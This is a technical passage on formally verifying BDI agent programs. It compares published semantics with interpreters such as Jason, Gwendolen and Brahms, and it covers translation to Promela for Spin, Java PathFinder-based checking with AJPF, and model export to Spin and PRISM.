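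The published rules also differ from one another. Under the Action rule of Vieira and colleagues, the plan advances as soon as `load` joins the set of actions due for execution, so the robot can go on to `move` even if loading fails. The 2010 rules suspend the intention until the outcome of `load` is known, and the robot does not `move` if loading fails. A claim that an agent behaves according to AgentSpeak's semantics is therefore incomplete without a citation to the paper that defines the rules used.

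In some places, whether Jason agrees with the rules depends on a setting. If an event has relevant plans but none of their contexts is true, the 2010 rules return the event to the set of pending events, unless it is a new goal. Jason can be set either to do much the same or to discard the event. Suppose the robot has a plan to sound an alarm when it perceives an obstacle, provided it is carrying a load. If it registers the load a moment after perceiving the obstacle, the alarm can still sound under the rules, but not if Jason has discarded the event.

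The release notes, which the Jason project (2024) has continued up to version 3.3, record further changes in behaviour:

| Version | Change | Possible effect on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9.5 (March 2007) | `-b` in a plan removes only the agent's own note of b | `-obstacle` no longer deletes an obstacle that the robot has perceived |
| 0.9.6 (May 2007) | dropping a desire also removes the related intentions | a delivery already under way stops |
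| 0.9.7 (August 2007) | new beliefs go to the front of the belief base | the first match for `free(A)` can be a different aisle |
| 1.3.7 (April 2012) | `1 - 1 - 1` no longer evaluates to 1 | a condition on remaining stock can change its truth value |
| 2.5 (June 2020) | failures cascade down the intention | the robot drives home after a failed unloading |
| 2.6 (September 2020) | revised goal states for the tests `.desire` and `.intend` | a plan whose context tests a goal may apply at different times |

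The right-hand column gives the effects that follow from applying each change to a suitable program. The notes don't describe these effects, and many programs would behave the same before and after. The table also mixes fixes for clear bugs, such as the arithmetic result in version 1.3.6, with deliberate changes to the language, such as the new failure handling.

Such mismatches also occur in languages other than Jason and in recent software. In 2025, Yang and Holvoet found that their vGOAL interpreter and checker computed different next states.

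### The same choices in GOAL, 3APL and Gwendolen

GOAL's published semantics allows any fair order of actions. De Boer and colleagues define the meaning of a GOAL agent as a set of fair traces, in which the agent considers every rule infinitely often, though a rule has no effect if it is not enabled when its turn comes. They add that the architecture running the program may fix the order arbitrarily, but their proofs apply only if that order is fair. Suppose an agent has two rules, "flash the light" and "if delivery is still a goal, move", and both are always enabled until the robot moves. The robot eventually moves in every fair trace. An interpreter that always took the first enabled rule would flash the light forever, so its only trace would be one that the published semantics excludes.

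Farwer and Dennis, in *Translating into an Intermediate Agent Layer*, say that 3APL, a BDI language from Utrecht, has a well-defined operational semantics. Its rules still need a deliberation strategy, which determines when the interpreter applies plan-selection rules and which plans it executes. Doan and colleagues encode this strategy explicitly for both 3APL and Jason, so their equivalence proofs cover it. If the same 3APL program is run under a different strategy, the model needs to use that strategy as well.

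Gwendolen is a BDI language whose interpreter uses the AIL. Farwer and Dennis describe the AIL as supplying a default function for selecting a plan, which the implementer of a language can override. As with Jason, you therefore need to know which function is in use to predict which of two applicable plans a Gwendolen agent will take. Jadex, a Java-based BDI platform, did not yet have a formal semantics when Farwer and Dennis wrote, unlike 3APL, so its interpreter was the only description a model could match.

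### Standard or record of behaviour

One view is that the written semantics is the standard, and an interpreter that departs from it is wrong. Part of the case for this view comes from Bordini and Hübner, who argue that without formal rules, people cannot understand a language precisely, prove general properties of it, or extend existing verification methods to its newer features. A standard also makes it possible to call an interpreter's behaviour a bug. Until April 2012, Jason evaluated `1 - 1 - 1` as 1, which would have been correct if Jason's behaviour defined the language. A proof from the rules can also cover every permitted selection function, so it still holds if the default function changes.

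The opposing view is that only the deployed interpreter matters, because it controls the robot. A robot running version 1.3.6 acted on the wrong number, and a model with correct arithmetic would have mispredicted what the robot did. Some features also had no standard for a model to match, since in 2010 Bordini and Hübner still listed the Prolog-like rules in the belief base, higher-order variables and many internal actions as lacking a formal semantics. They had also not yet combined the separately published extensions into one set of semantic rules.

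For a safety claim about a particular robot, the second view is right about what makes the claim true. The rules can support such a claim only if a further argument shows that they allow every run of the interpreter, and no such argument is available for failed plans in current versions of Jason. A verification-only interpreter needs a similar argument. For instance, Farwer and Dennis point out that if the user has written an intention-selection function for Jason, someone has to translate that function too.

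A sensible compromise is for the model to leave open the choices whose defaults users can replace and to follow the deployed release in everything else. This adds states and produces some false alarms, such as the low-battery run above. The verification result should also name the release, the settings and any Java classes it assumes. A team moving from Jason 2.4 to 2.5 would then know to recheck its results about failure handling, and could keep those that depend only on which applicable plan the robot selects.

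## Translating agent code into a checker's input language

Once a team has decided which rules, release and settings a model should follow, it has to write the model in a language the checker accepts. Researchers have done this by hand and with automatic translators. All the examples here use Spin, a checker whose input language, Promela, describes processes that run side by side, share variables and send messages through queues of fixed length.

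### Remote Agent, modelled by hand

In May 1999 a NASA program, Remote Agent, took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 as an experiment in autonomy. One of its three parts, the executive, carried out plans by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues modelled part of it for Spin in 1997, while it was still in development.

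A task on the spacecraft often depends on some condition, such as the camera being on. The task first locks the condition in a table, so that no other task can turn the camera off. A database records which conditions actually hold, and a background process, the daemon, compares it with the table. If a locked condition has failed, the daemon must interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

The model covered operations on the lock table and little else. It represented about 3,000 lines of Lisp in 500 lines of Promela, and it limited the number of tasks and conditions so that the search would finish. Havelund and colleagues made most of these simplifications informally, without proving that every error in the Lisp code would still appear in the model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about one week, and each run of Spin took at most 20 seconds.

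The checks covered two properties. A task should release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it should eventually stop. The checks found five errors, all of which were also in the Lisp code. One was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. The other four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interleave in an unexpected way. For example, if the daemon interrupted a task that was about to release a lock, the task ended with the lock still in place.

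Another of the errors was in the daemon itself, which repeats this loop:

```
compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
if no event has arrived since the last comparison:
    wait for the next event
```

Suppose a condition fails after the daemon tests for new events but before it starts to wait. The signal arrives before the daemon is waiting for it, so the daemon goes to sleep without repairing the mismatch. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the wait in a critical section, which stops other tasks from running between them.

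Two years later, less than a day after Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, the executive stopped because two of its processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could supply. The cause was the same gap between a test and a wait, in a different part of the executive. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the deadlock. Checking the 1997 model could not have revealed it either, because programmers wrote the faulty code after that verification had ended.

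This was a failure of coverage (the share of the deployed code that a model represents), not of faithfulness. Even a model bisimilar to the 1997 lock-table code would not have revealed errors in code written later. The team also was not trying to cover the whole executive, because its purpose was to evaluate the method.

The earlier result did help people find the new error. After the failure, Havelund and colleagues obtained the source code and tried to locate the bug over a weekend, knowing only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. The first of two groups picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The second group rewrote the core of the code in Java and used Java PathFinder, which at the time translated Java into Promela, the input language of Spin. Spin then reported the deadlock.

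### Making AgentSpeak finite

An automatic translator saves most of the manual work and treats every program the same way, but a mistake in the translator can affect every model it produces. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe the AgentSpeak translator in a toolkit named CASP. Promela needs a fixed size for every data structure and AgentSpeak has no such limits, so they defined a restricted language, AgentSpeak(F), where the F stands for "finite".

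The restrictions fall partly on what a programmer can write:

- The arguments of a belief must be constants or variables. A robot can believe `at(2,3)` but not `at(cell(2,3))`.
- A plan cannot set a goal with an unfilled variable, such as `!find_aisle(A)`, and get the value of `A` back. It can work around this by storing the answer as a belief and looking it up.
- A negated condition such as `not free(A)` cannot appear in a context while `A` is unfilled.
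- One predicate name cannot take different numbers of arguments.
- There are no plans for handling failure, which the paper leaves to future work.

The user also supplies nine upper limits. Three of them, such as the largest number of variables in a plan, describe the program text, and a tool could work them out. The other six apply while the agent runs and cap the number of beliefs, beliefs with the same predicate, pending events, plans in progress, actions waiting for execution and stored messages. If the program does arithmetic, the user must also ensure that the numbers stay within a finite range.

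The warehouse robot fits into this language with one change. The grammar has no initial goals, so the robot needs an extra plan that reacts to an order:

```
+order : true
    <- !deliver.

+!deliver : not (obstacle)
    <- load;
       move.
```

### The reasoning cycle in Promela

The translator stores most of the agent's data in channels, which are Promela's fixed-length queues. Promela has no strings, so every name becomes an integer.

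| Structure | Contents |
|---|---|
| `b` | the agent's beliefs |
| `p` | percepts, which all agents read |
| `m` | incoming messages |
| `e` | pending events |
| `i_data` | an array with one record for each plan in progress |
| `i` | the numbers of the records that are ready to run |
| `a` | actions from all agents that await execution |

Each record in `i_data` holds the plan's number, the next step, the triggering event, the values of the plan's variables and, for a subgoal, the number of the record that set it. The model therefore keeps the remaining plan steps.

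The cycle is a loop of four steps. The agent processes one message from `m`. It compares `b` with `p`, adds or removes beliefs, and puts an event in `e` for each change. It then takes the first event from `e` and creates a record for the first plan in the program text that applies. Finally, it takes the first number from `i` and executes one step of that record's plan. Each of the four steps is atomic, so nothing else can happen during it. Spin explores every order in which the steps of different agents can follow one another, which accounts for agents that run at different speeds.

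Each plan body becomes a procedure that looks up the next step and executes only that. For the delivery plan, the procedure amounts to this:

```
given record r:
    next step is 1:  append load to a;  set next step to 2;  append r to i
    next step is 2:  append move to a;  free r;  append r's parent to i
```

Suppose an order arrives, and the pallet falls while the robot is loading:

| Cycle | Event taken from `e` | Plans in progress | Action added to `a` |
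|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+order` | record 0 sets the goal "deliver" and waits | none |
| 2 | `+!deliver` | record 1 starts, with record 0 as its parent | `load` |
| 3 | `+obstacle`, for which there is no plan | record 1 finishes, and record 0 can run again | `move` |

In the third cycle, the robot requests `move` while `obstacle` is in `b`, so the translated model retains the fault that is absent from the atomic model.

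The user writes an environment process that reads actions from `a` and updates the percepts in `p`. The agent's plan continues as soon as an action is in `a`, without waiting for the result, so a robot in the translated model can request `move` even if loading has failed. This matches the Action rule of Vieira and colleagues but not Jason's 2010 rules.

### Beliefs and intentions as ordinary formulas

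Spin checks LTL formulas and has no operators for beliefs or intentions. The toolkit lets users write properties with four such operators and replaces each one with a test on the data structures:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| the robot believes `obstacle` | `obstacle` is in `b` |
| the robot intends `deliver` | a plan with the trigger `+!deliver` is among its intentions, including suspended ones |
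| the robot desires `deliver` | the event `+!deliver` is pending, or the robot intends `deliver` |
| the robot does `move` | the first action in `a` is the robot's `move` |

Between the first and second cycles above, the robot desires `deliver` but does not yet intend it, because the only plan in progress has the trigger `+order`. After the replacement, "the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle" becomes "the first action in `a` is never the robot's `move` while `obstacle` is in `b`". Spin can check this like any other LTL formula. The property language does not include the "next" operator.

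Bordini and colleagues take these definitions of belief, desire and intention from earlier work on AgentSpeak's operational semantics, so properties have a formally defined meaning. They explain how the translated Promela code works but do not prove that it has the same runs as the original program under those semantics.

Their other evidence is a case study with two cleaning robots. They checked six properties with Spin, which took about 66 seconds for one of them, and again with a second translation, into Java. Five properties held under both. This agreement makes coding errors in either translator less likely, but it is weaker evidence that the translators interpret AgentSpeak correctly, because the Java version follows the main ideas of the Promela version and would probably contain the same misinterpretations.

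### Brahms, a language without written rules

Brahms is a language from NASA Ames Research Center for simulating how people, robots and software work together. Its plans, called workframes, contain activities that take time. Agents also use thoughtframes to draw conclusions, which takes no time. A central scheduler checks how long each agent's current activity will last and moves the clock forward by the shortest of these times.

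Brahms had a simulator but no formal semantics, so a translator had no exact definition of the language to follow. Stocker (2013), in *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, wrote a formal semantics with 41 rules. He could not see the simulator's source code for confidentiality reasons, so he ran Brahms programs, worked out the rules from their output, and discussed doubtful points with Maarten Sierhuis, who designed the language. NASA engineers who used Brahms regularly then reviewed and confirmed the final draft, and built their own verification tool from it.

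This is good evidence that the rules describe what the designer intended, but weaker evidence of what the simulator does in unusual cases, since Stocker acknowledges that some functions are not apparent from using the system. The rules also leave out a feature he knew about, the probability that a conclusion will change a belief.

Stocker's translator reads a Brahms program into Java data structures and writes out Promela, with a separate copy of the rules for every agent. Promela's limited control structures made it hard to give each rule its own block of code, so some loops in the output cover several rules and some rules extend over several loops. Stocker compares the code with the rules one by one, but informally. He believes the translation is faithful and considers a formal proof beyond the scope of the thesis.

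Stocker also relied on testing. Spin can simulate a single run of a Promela program instead of exploring all its runs. As he added each rule, he ran the same small scenario in Brahms and in Spin and compared the clock and the changes to beliefs and facts. He fixed the translator until the outputs matched, then added more detail to the scenario. His first scenarios were as deterministic as possible. Once they contained free choices, he set up several Brahms simulations to produce all the possible outcomes. For models too large for that, he examined a few samples and judged whether a property should hold.

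Such tests compare individual runs, so they are good at exposing a rule that computes the wrong belief but poor at showing that the model is missing a run, especially in the larger scenarios. The two main case studies, a home-care robot and a hospital ward, also never used two of the constructs in the semantics: variables that apply a workframe to each matching agent in turn, and conditions that suspend a workframe when the agent detects a certain fact. Stocker did include one property that he expected to fail, and Spin found a counterexample, so the translated model was at least capable of failing a check.

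*Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies the translator to a rover that assists an astronaut. In the Brahms program, the astronaut takes up each possible activity with a probability of 25%, which becomes a free choice for verification. Webster and colleagues note that the exact figure doesn't affect the verification unless it is 0% or 100%, which is correct for properties that must hold on every run.

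Before checking the rover, they checked that the astronaut can adopt each of six goals. They wrote each check as "eventually the astronaut has this goal" and reported that all six hold. In ordinary LTL this result would be odd, because the formula must hold on every run, and an astronaut with a free choice can decline construction work every time. They probably tested whether *some* run reaches each goal, because they call the checks "reachability-style" and the checks explored fewer than half as many states as those on the rover. That test would catch a translator that dropped one of the choices altogether, but not one that dropped it only in certain circumstances.

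### Errors that translation invites

**Truncated data.** In the Java model of the Remote Agent deadlock, the event counter wraps back to 0 after 2. If three events arrived between two readings, the counter would return to its old value, and a task would wait when the real one would continue. Havelund and colleagues had not proved this shortcut harmless. They later used a tool that replaces the counters with facts such as "the task's count equals the event's count". When the tool cannot determine whether a fact is still true, it allows both possibilities, so the resulting model over-approximates the program's behavior.

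In AgentSpeak(F), a limit that is too small makes an assertion fail and stops the verification, so the user knows to raise the limit and does not receive a verdict about a shortened program. Shortening a scenario produces no such error. Webster and colleagues found a 12-hour working day too complex to check and reduced it to five hours, which they describe as an abstraction that removes repeated choices. This is safe if the last seven hours add nothing new, but a fault that builds up slowly, such as a battery running down, could appear only in those hours.

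**Wrong atomicity** in a model can hide an error. The Remote Agent daemon fails because something can happen between its test and its wait. If a modeller had put both into one atomic step, the model would have matched the repaired daemon and the checker would have found no error.

The sixth property of the cleaning robots also depends on atomicity. One robot carries garbage to another, which burns it. Bordini and colleagues expected that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the second robot's position. This fails if the second robot burns the last piece while the first is still beside it, because the first robot keeps its old belief until it next revises its beliefs. If the translator had updated all beliefs as soon as the environment changed, the model would not have included this run and the property would have held.

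**Lost events.** The AgentSpeak(F) translator removes the first event from the queue whether or not a plan applies to it, so the robot that registers its load just after perceiving an obstacle never sounds its alarm in the translated model, though it still can under Jason's 2010 rules. If an obstacle is present when the warehouse robot sets the goal "deliver", no plan applies and that event is lost too. The plan that set the goal is waiting for that event, and nothing in the published description of the translator puts it back in the queue.

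By default, the AgentSpeak(F) translator selects events in the order they arrive and rotates through the intentions. A user whose agent selects events or intentions differently has to rewrite the selection function in Promela, which means translating that part by hand.

The Brahms translator makes a larger change. Agents act in parallel in the semantics, but in the Promela code they take turns in a fixed order, because exploring every order would have made the model much bigger. Stocker considers the order secondary, since the scheduler keeps all the clocks synchronized. It can still matter when two agents change the same fact at the same clock time. In the hospital scenario, a robot refilled a patient's water jug and recorded it as full, and the patient immediately overwrote the record with an outdated belief that the jug was nearly empty. Spin caught this error, but with the order fixed,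 it would miss a clash that causes an error only when the agents act in the opposite order.

The translator also removes a choice within a single agent. When a workframe needs one agent that meets some condition, the semantics selects a match at random, but the Promela code always takes the first. If two nurses are free and only the second would mishandle a request, she never receives it in any run of the model. Stocker reports this difference and planned to make the selection more random in later work.

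## Checking the interpreter instead of a translation

A translator has to restate an agent language in the checker's terms, and both the AgentSpeak(F) and the Brahms translator changed some of the language's behaviour. The alternative is to leave the agent program in its interpreter and explore every run of the interpreter. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) calls this the model checking of programs, because the tool tests a property against all executions of the actual system rather than of a model. This works only if the tool can find all those executions, which is feasible for Java because Java code runs on a virtual machine (a program that executes compiled Java instructions), and a modified virtual machine can control every choice made during execution.

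### Java PathFinder

Java PathFinder (JPF) is a virtual machine of this kind. The early version that found the Remote Agent deadlock translated Java into Promela, but later versions execute compiled Java directly. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that JPF keeps backtrack points, which are saved states it can return to.

Suppose the Java code for the warehouse picks at random whether a pallet falls during loading. JPF saves the state at that choice and first runs the case where no pallet falls. When that run ends or reaches a state JPF has already recorded, JPF restores the saved state and runs the case where a pallet falls. Similarly, if either of two threads could run next, JPF tries both.

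JPF recognises a repeated state by its hash, a number computed from the program's objects and the current position of each thread. Two different states could in principle have the same hash, and JPF would then wrongly skip one. JPF also reduces the number of states by combining instructions that affect only one thread into a single transition.

### An interpreter built for checking

The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages. An AIL agent stores its beliefs, plans, intentions, messages and current stage in the reasoning cycle, much like the configurations of Vieira and colleagues. The interpreter's designer writes each rule of the operational semantics as a Java class with two main methods, one that tests the rule's condition and one that carries out its transition.

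Gwendolen is the language most closely tied to the AIL. According to Dennis and colleagues, it began as a side effect of early design work on the AIL, and Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, describes it as providing the AIL's default semantics. The warehouse robot looks like this in Gwendolen:

```
:name: robot

:Initial Goals:
deliver [perform]

:Plans:
+!deliver [perform] : {~B obstacle} <- load, move;
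```

The word `perform` marks a goal that consists of carrying out some steps, as opposed to making something true. The AIL stores an intention as a table, with one row for each step. After the robot adopts the plan, its intention is:

| Event | Step | Condition for this step |
|---|---|---|
| `+!deliver` | `load` | does not believe `obstacle` |
| `+!deliver` | `move` | none |

The plan's condition applies only to the first row, so the robot still moves after the pallet falls. The AIL also allows a condition on each later row. If a designer copied `not obstacle` to the second row, the robot would stop, as it does in the GOAL version.

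Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is JPF with extensions for agents. Its controller runs one reasoning step of one agent at a time. As Jensen describes it, a scheduler keeps a list of the agents that are awake, and AJPF explores every choice of which runs next. The run ends when every agent is asleep and the environment has stopped changing.

### From Java objects to a numbered node

AJPF runs on two virtual machines. The agents run on JPF's virtual machine, which runs on an ordinary one where AJPF keeps its records. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster) describes how information passes from one to the other.

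Take the moment when the robot has loaded and has just perceived the pallet, and let the property be "the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle". Before the run starts, AJPF finds the two propositions in the property, B(robot, obstacle) and A(robot, move), and creates Java objects for them on both machines. The state then becomes a node as follows:

1. The interpreter finishes a step. On JPF's machine, the object for B(robot, obstacle) searches the robot's beliefs, finds `obstacle` and sets a field to true. The object for A(robot, move) finds that the last action was `load` and sets its field to false.
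2. JPF detects a transition and gives the new state a number, say 2.
3. A listener, which is code on the ordinary machine that JPF notifies of each transition, reads the two fields and records the number, the two values and the edge from the previous node.

If the numbers match those in the robot's earlier transition system, the records for the faulty run end like this:

```
States:
2: B(robot,obstacle()) = true;   A(robot,move()) = false;
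4: B(robot,obstacle()) = true;   A(robot,move()) = true;

Edges:
2-->4
```

The record doesn't include the remaining plan steps, but JPF compared the whole Java state before assigning the number. States 0 and 1 have the same labels but remain separate nodes because the robot's intentions differ, so AJPF avoids the false alarm that resulted from merging them.

The finished records form a Kripke structure, on which AJPF runs its LTL algorithm. AJPF therefore still checks a model, but it builds the model by running the interpreter, so nobody has to write the language's rules again in Promela.

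### Decisions the interpreter's designer makes

The proposition objects update their fields after each "step". The interpreter's designer decides what a step is, and according to *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, it is usually one semantic rule or one whole reasoning cycle. The listener reads the fields only when JPF detects a transition, typically where either of two agents could go next or where the code makes a random choice. Beliefs that appear and disappear between transitions can therefore go unrecorded, even if the fields update after every rule.

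The property language has no "next" operator. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain that the correct meaning of "next step" in a BDI program is not always simple to determine, and that leaving the operator out also simplified the algorithm.

AJPF checks whether an agent believes something by calling a method of the interpreter, so the answer depends on the language and can change whether a formula passes. Suppose the robot stores `distance(0.5)` and has a rule that anything closer than one metre is an obstacle. The AIL's default method applies such rules, so B(robot, obstacle) is true. Jensen integrated the AIL with AORTA, a component that lets agents reason about roles and obligations. Under AORTA's semantics, an agent believes a fact only if the fact is in its belief base, so B(robot, obstacle) would be false.

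The definition of a goal also varies between interpreters. An AIL agent has no separate list of goals, so the interpreter works them out from the agent's intentions. Dennis and colleagues changed this method for their GOAL interpreter so that it ignores `perform` goals, which they used to represent GOAL's actions. A checker that used the changed method on the robot above would report that the robot has no goal to deliver.

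The action operator has a fixed definition, but it can surprise users because it refers to the agent's last action rather than what the agent is doing now. Suppose the robot drives down a clear aisle and stops, and a pallet falls in front of it a minute later. When the robot perceives the pallet, it believes there is an obstacle, and its last action is still `move`. The property fails, although the robot has done nothing wrong. The earlier five-state model avoided this by assuming that obstacles appear only during loading.

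Suppose one run adds the beliefs `free(left)` and `free(right)` in that order, and another adds them in the reverse order. If the interpreter keeps beliefs in a list, JPF treats the two states as different and explores everything after them twice. Five beliefs can be added in 120 different orders. The interpreter therefore has to store sets in a canonical form, such as alphabetical order, that doesn't depend on the order in which the elements were added.

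Sorting an agent's beliefs is harmless only if its behaviour doesn't depend on their order. In Jason the order matters, because Jason uses the first belief that matches a plan's context. If an AIL version of Jason sorted its beliefs, the robot could take the left aisle every time, when the robot running on Jason would sometimes go right.

Designers can mark a stretch of Java code as atomic, which stops JPF from backtracking to explore alternatives inside it. Dennis and colleagues use atomic sections where thread interactions don't affect the agents, for instance while the system starts up. If a designer put the robot's `load`, its next perception and its `move` into one atomic section, JPF could no longer explore both outcomes of a choice the environment makes during that section.

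### Is it the code that will run?

The main argument for AJPF is that its results apply to the deployed program rather than an idealised version of it. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* considers this an advantage in certification, where an authority wants evidence about the real system. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* repeats the argument. It acknowledges in a footnote that Gwendolen runs as compiled code on a Java virtual machine, but maintains that AJPF still verifies the agent's source code exhaustively. The paper, dated October 2022, proposes a design but reports no verification of its own, so it adds no new evidence for the claim.

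The claim is strongest for an agent that runs on the AIL interpreter in operation, as Gwendolen agents normally do, because the same parser and Java classes then read and execute the program both during checking and in operation. But the deployed agent runs on an ordinary virtual machine and acts in the real world, while the checked agent ran in an environment written in Java. To check agents that will run on several computers, developers have to turn the whole system into one program on one computer, because AJPF can only check systems in that form.

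The robot may instead run on its language's standard interpreter. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* argues that this interpreter and the AIL version implement the same operational semantics, so choosing between them should be like choosing between C compilers. It recommends the AIL version where certification matters, but acknowledges that standard interpreters are often more efficient, easier to use and more up to date.

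The comparison with C compilers is weaker than it sounds. C compilers may behave differently wherever the C standard leaves a choice open, so an engineer who tests a program with one compiler has to test it again with another. Agent languages leave larger choices open. By default, the AIL picks the first applicable plan and the first intention in a queue, while a team using Jason may have written its own selection functions. Jason also handles failed plans differently from its published rules, so an AIL version that followed those rules exactly would behave differently from the deployed agent when a plan failed.

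Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the Java classes in their GOAL interpreter correctly implement the rules the designers had in mind, or that those rules are equivalent to GOAL's published ones. They call verifying the Java classes a significant task and leave it aside. As for the rules, the designers had to represent both GOAL's actions and its "if φ holds, do a" rules as AIL plans, and to extract the agent's goals from intentions, which GOAL doesn't have.

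By default, the AIL takes the first applicable plan. This also conflicts with GOAL's requirement of a fair order of actions, so a faithful GOAL version has to replace that default.

Jason is written in Java, so running it on JPF would avoid the need for a second interpreter. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* considers this feasible but expects that a standard interpreter would need significant changes, including canonical sets. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that, without atomic sections and instructions on which data to ignore, even a small program in JACK, a commercial Java agent platform, might have too many states to check.

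### The price of running the real interpreter

Dennis and colleagues reran the example of the two cleaning robots, using the same property that Spin had checked in 65 seconds:

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated to Promela, checked with Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated to Java, checked with an older JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| Gwendolen version, checked with AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

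AJPF needed well over a second per state, while Spin explored about 5,000 states per second. A single AJPF transition can involve a whole reasoning cycle, with thousands of Java instructions running on a virtual machine that is itself a Java program. Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the original AgentSpeak program in Gwendolen for AJPF, so only the times for Spin and the older JPF come from the original. JPF had also changed between the two experiments, so the drop from 18 hours to 9 is weak evidence about the effect of the AIL.

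Checking several properties takes longer still, because AJPF normally rebuilds the model for each one. Model generation was therefore separated from property checking, so that AJPF builds the model once and a faster tool checks the properties.

### Exporting the model to Spin

Hunter and colleagues had already used JPF in this way for Brahms. They wrote a Brahms simulator in Java and had JPF produce a Promela model from it. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* extends the idea to any language with an AIL interpreter. AJPF skips its own LTL algorithm, keeps recording nodes and edges, and writes them to a file:

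1. Declare a true-or-false variable for each proposition.
2. For each node, print a label such as `state2`, then set every variable to its value in that node.
3. Print a jump to each successor. If there are several, make the jumps alternatives in a free choice.
4. If a node has no successors, print a command that displays "end state".

For the warehouse robot this gives:

```
bool obstacle, moved;

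active proctype JPFModel() {
state0: obstacle = false; moved = false;
        if
        :: goto state1
        :: goto state2
        fi;
state1: obstacle = false; moved = false;
        goto state3;
state2: obstacle = true;  moved = false;
        goto state4;
state3: obstacle = false; moved = true;
        printf("end state\n");
state4: obstacle = true;  moved = true;
        printf("end state\n");
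}
```

Dennis, Fisher and Webster call this process straightforward, and it is much simpler than translating a reasoning cycle, but the published algorithm can still change the model's runs. After `state3` displays its message, Promela continues to the next line, `state4`. In the exported model, a robot that has delivered safely down a clear aisle would then believe there is an obstacle. The paper's example has only one end state, on the last line, so the problem doesn't appear there. A jump to the end of the process would fix this, and the released tool may already include one.

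Setting the variables one after another causes a subtler problem. Suppose a more careful robot waits until someone removes the pallet and then moves. One node has `obstacle` true and `moved` false, and the next has the opposite values. If the file sets `moved` first, both variables are true for one step, and Spin reports a violation that cannot occur in the program. Promela's `d_step` construct makes several assignments count as one step, but the published algorithm doesn't use it.

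### Six properties of a satellite leader

The Spin experiment used a Gwendolen agent that leads a formation of four satellites, assigning each a position and waiting for replies. Each time the agent acted, messages from the satellites might or might not arrive, so AJPF had to explore every combination.

The first property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Each of the next four added the assumption, for one more satellite, that whenever the leader has told the satellite its position, the leader will eventually believe the satellite is holding that position. The sixth added an assumption about the shape of the formation.

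| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF with export | Spin's share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 9 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 29 s | 11 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 6 | no result | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

For a single property, the export saves no time because generating the model takes almost all of it. Generation time grows with the number of propositions AJPF has to track. For the sixth property, AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the automaton, so only Spin could check it.

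Reusing one model for several properties saves more time. The sixth property contains every proposition in the other five, so the model generated for it could be used to check all six. Based on the figures in the table, this would take about 23 minutes in total, compared with roughly 80 for checking the first five separately with AJPF. Dennis, Fisher and Webster recommend reuse for this reason, though they timed each property with its own model. A team has to choose its propositions before it generates the model, so if it later wants to check something about the leader's fuel, it has to run AJPF again.

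Exporting also prevents AJPF from stopping early. When AJPF checks only "eventually p", it can abandon a path as soon as p becomes true, but an export intended for several properties has to include the rest of the path.

The papers disagree about whether exporting the model weakens its match to the program. Yang and Holvoet (2025) write that translating to Spin and PRISM raises new concerns about a semantic gap. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* in effect answers that AJPF's own LTL algorithm already worked on an automatically generated abstraction, so passing the same abstraction to another checker makes no significant difference. This is right about the nodes and edges, but the exported file is itself a program in another language, and the two problems above arise from that language's rules. Both would be easy to fix and test for, unlike an error in translating a whole reasoning cycle.

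For certification, regulators may require tool qualification, which is evidence that a verification tool itself works correctly. A company that exports models from AJPF to Spin would then have to qualify both tools, and possibly the combination, which can take a great deal of time and money. However, Spin's LTL algorithm has been used for decades, and Dennis, Fisher and Webster concede that there is much weaker assurance that AJPF's own algorithm is correct. They suggest that AJPF could save and reload its models, which would avoid both regenerating them and using a second tool.

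### Probabilities and PRISM

Exporting to PRISM, a checker for probabilistic models, requires a probability on every edge, but JPF doesn't record any when it branches. The usual Java method for a random choice doesn't help, because it draws a decimal number between 0 and 1, and JPF would have to create a branch for each of an enormous number of possible values.

Dennis, Fisher and Webster wrote a Java class called `Choice`, which holds a list of options with their probabilities. In normal operation, it draws a random number and uses the probabilities to pick an option. Under AJPF, a replacement method intercepts the draw and creates one branch for each option. A listener then reads the current option's probability and attaches it to the edge for that branch.

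If the warehouse used this class for the pallet, the robot's first line in the PRISM file would look roughly like this:

```
[] state=0 -> 0.9:(state'=1) & (obstacle'=false) & (moved'=false)
            + 0.1:(state'=2) & (obstacle'=true)  & (moved'=false);
```

AJPF never executes the code that draws the random number, so verification would not detect a bug there. If the code returned the wrong option half the time, PRISM would still calculate with 0.9 and 0.1. This matters little while only the simulated environment uses `Choice`, but it would matter for an agent language with probabilistic features, because its deployed interpreter would run that code.

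The first test used a Gwendolen agent that flies an unmanned aircraft and has three plans. When another aircraft is on a collision course, the radar reports it with probability 0.9, and the agent evades if it believes the report. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that, whenever a collision is possible, the aircraft eventually evades. It calculated the same probability for a larger version with 22 plans, in which the aircraft also asks an air traffic control agent for permission to taxi and take off.

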